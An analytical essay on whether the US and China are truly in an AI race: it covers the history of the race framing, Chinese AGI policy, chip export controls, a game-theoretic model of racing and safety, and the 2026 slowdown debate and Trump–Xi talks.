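They date the fear to 2017, when China published its AI plan. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. That year, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on American companies would make them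 fall behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, cited China in arguing for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts.

These early warnings were mostly about falling behind in general. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a more specific idea became popular among Biden administration officials, that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate for good. Several of Trump's officials reject that premise. His adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. Officials kept using the word "race" even though the goal had changed from AGI to market share, which has no end point.

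Companies also used the idea of a race to support opposite policies. Anthropic cited competition with China when it asked for tighter export controls, while Nvidia argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. A government that accepts the race framing still needs other grounds for choosing between these policies.

This history shows who benefited from the claim, but they could still be right. Yi-Ling Liu accepts that some advocates sincerely believe it. Some had no product to sell, such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that funded think tanks that influenced the Biden administration's approach. The article discloses that the foundation, under a new name, is Transformer's main funder.

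### What the Chinese government is aiming for

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". By their account, most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods are probably not enough to reach it. They saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that the real race to AGI is between American companies.

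Chinese policy documents largely support the view that China is not racing to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the government's fullest statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the initiative aims to put AI to use throughout the economy, with a target of 90 percent adoption by 2030. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, as Rampell did, and to electricity and the internet.

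The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, mentions AGI in a clause about exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence". Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. It also suggests that "exploring" reflects doubt about whether larger models are the only route. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) reads the clause similarly and adds that the Chinese term does not necessarily have the connotations of the English "AGI".

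In *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, an online discussion of the clause, one commenter pointed out that the same Chinese term had appeared in AI plans since 2017 and might be better translated as "general-purpose" AI. Someone replied that a five-year plan matters more than those earlier documents because it sets the government's top priorities. Both points are reasonable. The clause makes AGI part of national policy but sets no date or budget.

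Computing power is a more practical test, because American companies expect to need enormous amounts of it to build AGI. Colin Kahl estimates in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that American companies have about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies have about 10 percent. Transformer found no concerted effort by Beijing to centralize China's computing power.

That finding has needed some qualification since July 2026, when officials and engineers presented a national computing grid in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), the first stage, a database that lists the country's computing resources in real time, is about 70 percent complete. In the second stage, over the next five years, the network would begin to coordinate computing tasks among selected companies. In the third, which could take another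 decade or two, anyone could use the grid as they use electricity.

This looks more like a public utility than a crash programme to build AGI. But the state-backed manufacturer Sugon announced at the same conference that it had completed a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. A government that wanted to concentrate computing power on one developer could start with such a cluster.

### What the critics may be missing

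The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI have said that they want AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Yi-Ling Liu counters that Chinese companies spend far less than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock-market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But DeepSeek came close to the frontier with much less computing power than its competitors, so low spending is weak evidence of low ambition. The race between companies probably includes Chinese ones, even if their government has not joined it.

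The Chinese state is also heavily supporting AI. In its Five-Year Plan it promises "extraordinary measures" to make the country technologically self-reliant, and it plans to quadruple AI computing capacity by 2030, according to China Money Network's *China’s Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026). This spending is consistent with either spreading AI through the economy or pursuing AGI, since both require chips and data centres, but it would make a later change of aim easier.

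AI also has military uses. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the plan prioritises the Chinese military's move to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI and autonomous systems. In *The Great AI Game*, a study for an Austrian institute in cooperation with the country's defence ministry, Späth (2026) argues that AI is a race between the United States and China in which the first to finish wins. One of his examples is the US military's use of AI in February 2026 to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours.

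Examples like this show that AI already gives armies an advantage, but not that the advantage is permanent. Späth himself describes how open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. Two militaries can compete in this way for decades without either gaining a permanent lead.

It is harder to answer the objection that China's plans may be secret or may change. Trivium China notes that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, appeared in the Five-Year Plan only months after they became popular, so Chinese policy can change quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote an influential 2024 essay on AGI, expected China to mobilize once it understood what was at stake.

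Both possibilities are real, but analysts who discounted a lack of evidence in the same way helped to create the mistaken belief in a missile gap. A state AGI programme would probably need chips and electricity on a scale that outsiders could detect, so the lack of evidence for one is some reason to doubt that it exists, though a weaker reason with each year since anyone last looked.

There is much stronger evidence that the United States and China are competing over AI adoption and exports than that they are racing to AGI, because both governments openly pursue adoption and exports. VandeHei reports that Chinese companies made five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Kahl thinks the most likely result is that American companies stay ahead in the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models around the world and build AI into machines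 and factories. Neither country would then have won, since each would lead in only part of the field.

### One chip, four readings

Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, report on their own study of how people talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder compared US government texts, articles from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, and posts on Reddit and on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. They identified the dominant way in which each group of texts treated the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had used:

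- **US government:** a chokepoint that leaks. A House committee accused Nvidia of designing chips to get around export controls and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore.
- **Xinhua:** a blockade that failed. Its articles claimed that sanctions only push Chinese companies to innovate.
- **Reddit:** a reason for Nvidia's share price to move.
- **Zhihu:** a sign of dependence. Engineers cheered DeepSeek but noted that it still relied on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips.

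Officials in the two countries thus drew opposite conclusions from the same hardware, while many people online were thinking about money or engineering.

Liu and Widder explain this with a cycle. Someone claims there is a race, and a government uses the claim to authorize spending, restrictions and new institutions. People then cite those measures as proof of the race. For example, export controls led Nvidia to make a weaker chip for China. DeepSeek did well with it, and American officials treated its success as a reason for more controls. Data centres can work in a similar way. Investors build them because they believe progress requires ever more computing power, and the finished buildings then seem to confirm the belief.

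The two researchers conclude from this that the race described in the commentary is not a fact. Their comparison cannot establish this, because it covers what people said about DeepSeek, not what the governments were planning. It does show that new spending and restrictions are poor evidence of a race when officials have justified them by claiming that one exists.

### Chinese objections to the Sputnik comparison

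Chinese state media have rejected the analogy. In *DeepSeek shrugs at Sputnik metaphor*, Zhou (2025), a researcher at China Daily's institute, asked DeepSeek's model about it and quoted its advice to avoid "label-based narratives", but conceded that the answer was not the company's position. People's Daily's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) blames the comparison on a Cold War habit of treating every foreign success as a threat. It contrasts the closely guarded technology of the 1950s with Chinese models that anyone can use.

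The contrast is fair for R1, but both outlets have an interest in making it. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, and its article also criticizes American chip restrictions. Zhou adds that attempts to contain China are futile because its rise is "unstoppable", which is itself a claim about who will win. Although state media rejected the idea of a race in English, Xinhua had already celebrated R1 in Chinese as an "arrival out of nowhere" that put China in the lead.

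### Whether the story could make itself true

Even if China is not racing to AGI now, American talk of a race could lead it to start. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" partly for this reason. Several essays in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raise the same concern. In one of them, the historian of war Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can drive such contests as much as real threats do.

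The process could begin when Washington restricts China's access to chips because it thinks China is racing. Beijing then pays to develop its own chips and looks for ways to put pressure on the United States, and Washington takes both as confirmation. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a snowball effect and describes it as already under way. Paul Triolo describes a more dangerous version in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. If a government believed, even wrongly, that its rival was about to reach AGI, it might attack the rival's data centres or, in Beijing's case, move against Taiwan, which makes the most advanced AI chips.

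There are a few weak early signs of a race. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote that he had no choice but to join a "cruel arms race" and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. But Liu was writing about rival companies and the future of his own job, and did not mention a contest between governments.

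Confirming the prediction would require evidence that China changed course and that American race claims were a cause. According to Triolo, one visible sign of a change would be Chinese planners steering computing power to one or two companies. Another would be a national AGI target with a date and a budget. The best evidence of causation would be Chinese officials or internal documents attributing the change to American statements or export controls.

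Timing alone would not be enough to confirm the prediction, because progress in AI could also persuade Beijing to pursue AGI. More spending on Chinese chips would not be enough either, because the State Council had already named high-end chips as a weakness in 2017, five years before the first broad American export controls. Successful negotiations would count against the prediction. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue their talks on AI at a summit in Shenzhen in mid-November 2026.

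## How the analogy is used in policy and in the debate on AI safety

American politicians agreed within days that DeepSeek-R1 was a warning, but they disagreed about what to do. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer compared the news to Sputnik and asked Congress for legislation and investment. He said that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind "everywhere", and that the real danger was China reaching AGI first (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*). He also said that DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's App Store within hours of the company's announcement, but it took about a week.

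David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, used R1's release to defend Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Transformer quotes Sacks as saying that R1 proved Trump right, because the order "hamstrung" American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same.

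Bloomberg Government's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025) reports that by 29 January, lawmakers and companies were responding to DeepSeek with proposals for tighter export controls, more research funding and lighter regulation. Senator Ted Cruz blamed Biden's policies for DeepSeek's progress. Senator Mark Warner wanted to keep China from getting the best American models, while Senator John Cornyn thought it was good news that American companies could build on a Chinese model. Some of these positions predated the DeepSeek shock. Senator Chuck Schumer, for example, said he had already made AI a top priority in the previous Congress.

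### Tighter or looser chip controls

Both sides of the debate over export controls pointed out that DeepSeek had come close to the frontier despite the restrictions. Nvidia called the controls misguided, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own chips.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he wrote his essay on export controls because newcomers to the subject had misread DeepSeek's low costs. He argues that companies put their savings into more capable models, in which case the number of chips a country has still limits what it can build. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap. Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes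 with the Chinese companies that want them, so both have a commercial interest in export controls.

The US government has both loosened and tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. It agreed to let China buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, under licence. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that week that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind. If he is right, the restrictions still hurt China, but offering it American chips has not kept it dependent on them.

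### What was already under way

Several policies that people associate with the DeepSeek shock came before it:

- **20 January 2025:** Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1.
- **21 January:** Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies to invest up to $500 billion in American data centres over four years.
- **23 January:** Trump signed a new order that called for an AI action plan within 180 days.
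- **27 January:** Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent.

The panic cannot have caused the first three. Sacks was defending a decision that Trump had made a week earlier, before most people in Washington had heard of R1. The panic could still have influenced the action plan, which the White House published in July as *Winning the Race*.

The plan opens with a line about a race for global dominance. It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI (especially by the military), and pressure on states not to regulate. Companies had encouraged this approach. In its advice on the plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited competition with it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright limits on training data.

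In 1958, Congress and Eisenhower created a space agency and paid for science education. After R1, the government instead relied mainly on private investment and on removing rules, and founded no institution on the scale of NASA. The 1958 education act had an estimated cost of $887 million, or roughly $10 billion in today's dollars. Stargate's target is about 50 times as large, but companies set that target, and the money is for buildings and chips, whereas the act paid for training people.

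The United States therefore mobilized on an enormous scale around the time of R1, but most of the mobilization had already started. R1 gave supporters of the mobilization a new argument. This only partly meets the fifth condition of a Sputnik moment, which requires the shock to lead to the mobilization.

### Race arguments against regulation

The argument that safety rules would help China is also older than R1. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Andreessen Horowitz funded a website, stopsb1047.com, that warned the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting mainly that it covered only the largest models.

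In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a larger bill. Supporters warned that without the ban, the United States would lose to China. The ban did not become law. A group funded by Meta ran advertisements with a similar message, and the group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China an opening.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, rejects three assumptions behind arguments for loosening AI safety rules to keep a technological lead: that such a lead lasts, that safety rules slow development substantially, and that the time saved helps national security more than the lost safety harms it. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months.

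That is good evidence that a lead is hard to keep, but not that a short lead is useless. The evidence against the second assumption is less direct, because much of the research on whether regulation hinders innovation concerns environmental rules, as Abiri acknowledges, and AI companies may respond differently. Whether the third assumption holds depends on how competition affects developers' precautions.

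### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

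The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much each team minds another winning. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. The second team has two options:

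- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ.
- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the second team, so the expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).

The two options are equally good when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the second team would gain by overtaking. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by enmity, with a maximum of 1. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula without the intermediate algebra.

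| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster | Second team's payoff from either option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% | 0.6 |

Halving the lead triples the chance of disaster, and halving enmity brings it back down.

In the model, teams are also safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, because a team that cannot tell whether it is behind has less reason to gamble. In their abstract, the three researchers say that danger increases the more teams know about each other, but their detailed results don't always show this. For two teams with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, about 56 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if both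 know everything. So once developers know their own strength, learning about a rival can make them safer. The model is therefore no clear argument against Fist's proposal, made after R1, to assess foreign AI systems.

The model assumes that the race has one finish line and one winner, that every team feels the same enmity, and that precautions always slow a team down. In practice, some safety work makes a product more useful, and countries can make agreements. The researchers mention several possible refinements, such as uncertain capabilities and different levels of enmity. Nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1, so the formula shows whether each factor raises or lowers the risk but cannot be used to estimate the actual risk.

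### A bigger lead or less hostility

In the formula, safety improves if the lead grows or if enmity falls, so both sides of the policy debate can use it. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for a bigger lead in his 2024 essay, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, the United States could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

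Critics of the race framing would rather reduce enmity. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest doing this by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. But one policy can affect both enmity and the size of the lead. If export controls increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety level would stay at 0.4.

Aschenbrenner's argument has a further problem. In the model, the lead that matters is the one over the second-placed team, whatever its nationality. If the leading American company's closest competitor is another American company, a long lead over China does little for safety unless the American companies also agree to slow down.

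In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reject Aschenbrenner's strategy. They doubt that the United States could build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without first provoking a Chinese attack. They also doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, and warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home.

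They describe three dangers of racing. The first is that the United States might lose. The second is war. Governments in a hurry might let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, and each side could misjudge the other's strength because AI is harder to count than missiles, which analysts badly miscounted during the missile gap. They also discuss the kind of preventive attack that Triolo fears, but concede that it may be unlikely, since both countries have nuclear weapons and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

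The third danger, which they consider potentially the worst, is that people lose control of AI altogether. They argue that developers can build advanced AI faster if they do not make it safe, and that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation harder. They consider the possible harm too great to ignore, though they do not claim that disaster is certain.

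Their proposals are fairly modest. They think a worldwide halt would be hard to verify, and that better algorithms would eventually make it possible to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They have more hope for safety research shared between countries. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt both countries. The same reasoning could apply to AI, since no country would benefit if another lost control of its AI.

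The best reply is that a bigger lead is still desirable even if all three dangers are real. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up. Chip controls slow the follower, so the leader can stay ahead without cutting its own precautions. The formula implies that safety would get worse if the United States gave up its lead and enmity did not fall as fast. This argument holds even if Beijing is not racing to AGI, because Chinese companies could still catch up.

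This argument is a strong reply to anyone who would let the lead shrink. But it assumes that chip controls do not increase hostility as much as they extend the lead, and that Americans would use some of the lead to work on safety. The second assumption came up for debate in 2026.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 May Trump called off the signing of an executive order under which AI companies would voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Fortune, 2026). The order had followed Anthropic's April announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in much of the world's software.

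*Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump signed a version of the order twelve days later, without a ceremony. It was not immediately clear how much the text had changed. The order gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, less than some in the industry had expected, and participation remained voluntary. Warner welcomed it but said the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". Concern about China delayed the policy and may have weakened it, but the evidence of danger from one model was enough to get it signed.

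The next request went much further. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve AI more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the call. This was close to what Aschenbrenner had described, since the heads of top American companies wanted to use some of their lead for safety.

Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown, saying on 13 September that the United States must keep its lead over China and that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, according to *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* (Hürriyet Daily News). Within days he was calling the campaign for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefited China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy to contain China, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao,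 2026).

Garekar (2026) notes in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies also called the companies' concerns overblown or self-serving. The charge of self-interest has some basis, because a slowdown that applied to everyone could protect the companies already in front. But their warnings could still be true, and a slowdown would also cost them revenue.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposed principles for AI legislation. A longer slowdown would use up more of the American lead. A law might, for example, make companies wait two or three months before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the lead is about six months, a single wait would use up a third to a half of it, unless Chinese developers also waited. Repeated waits could use up all of it. The United States could therefore slow down alone only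 for a short time without losing its lead, which is why the talks with China matter.

### Talks between Trump and Xi

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the administration's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

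Trump and Xi next met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He insisted that competition would not affect this agreement, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

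The agreement addresses one of the dangers that Rendall and his co-authors describe, the automation of decisions about war. It does not slow the development of AI, and Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the other was complying. The new American chip restrictions had come three days before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The two governments have agreed to limit the military use of AI while competing to develop it, but neither has offered to give up any of its own progress. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
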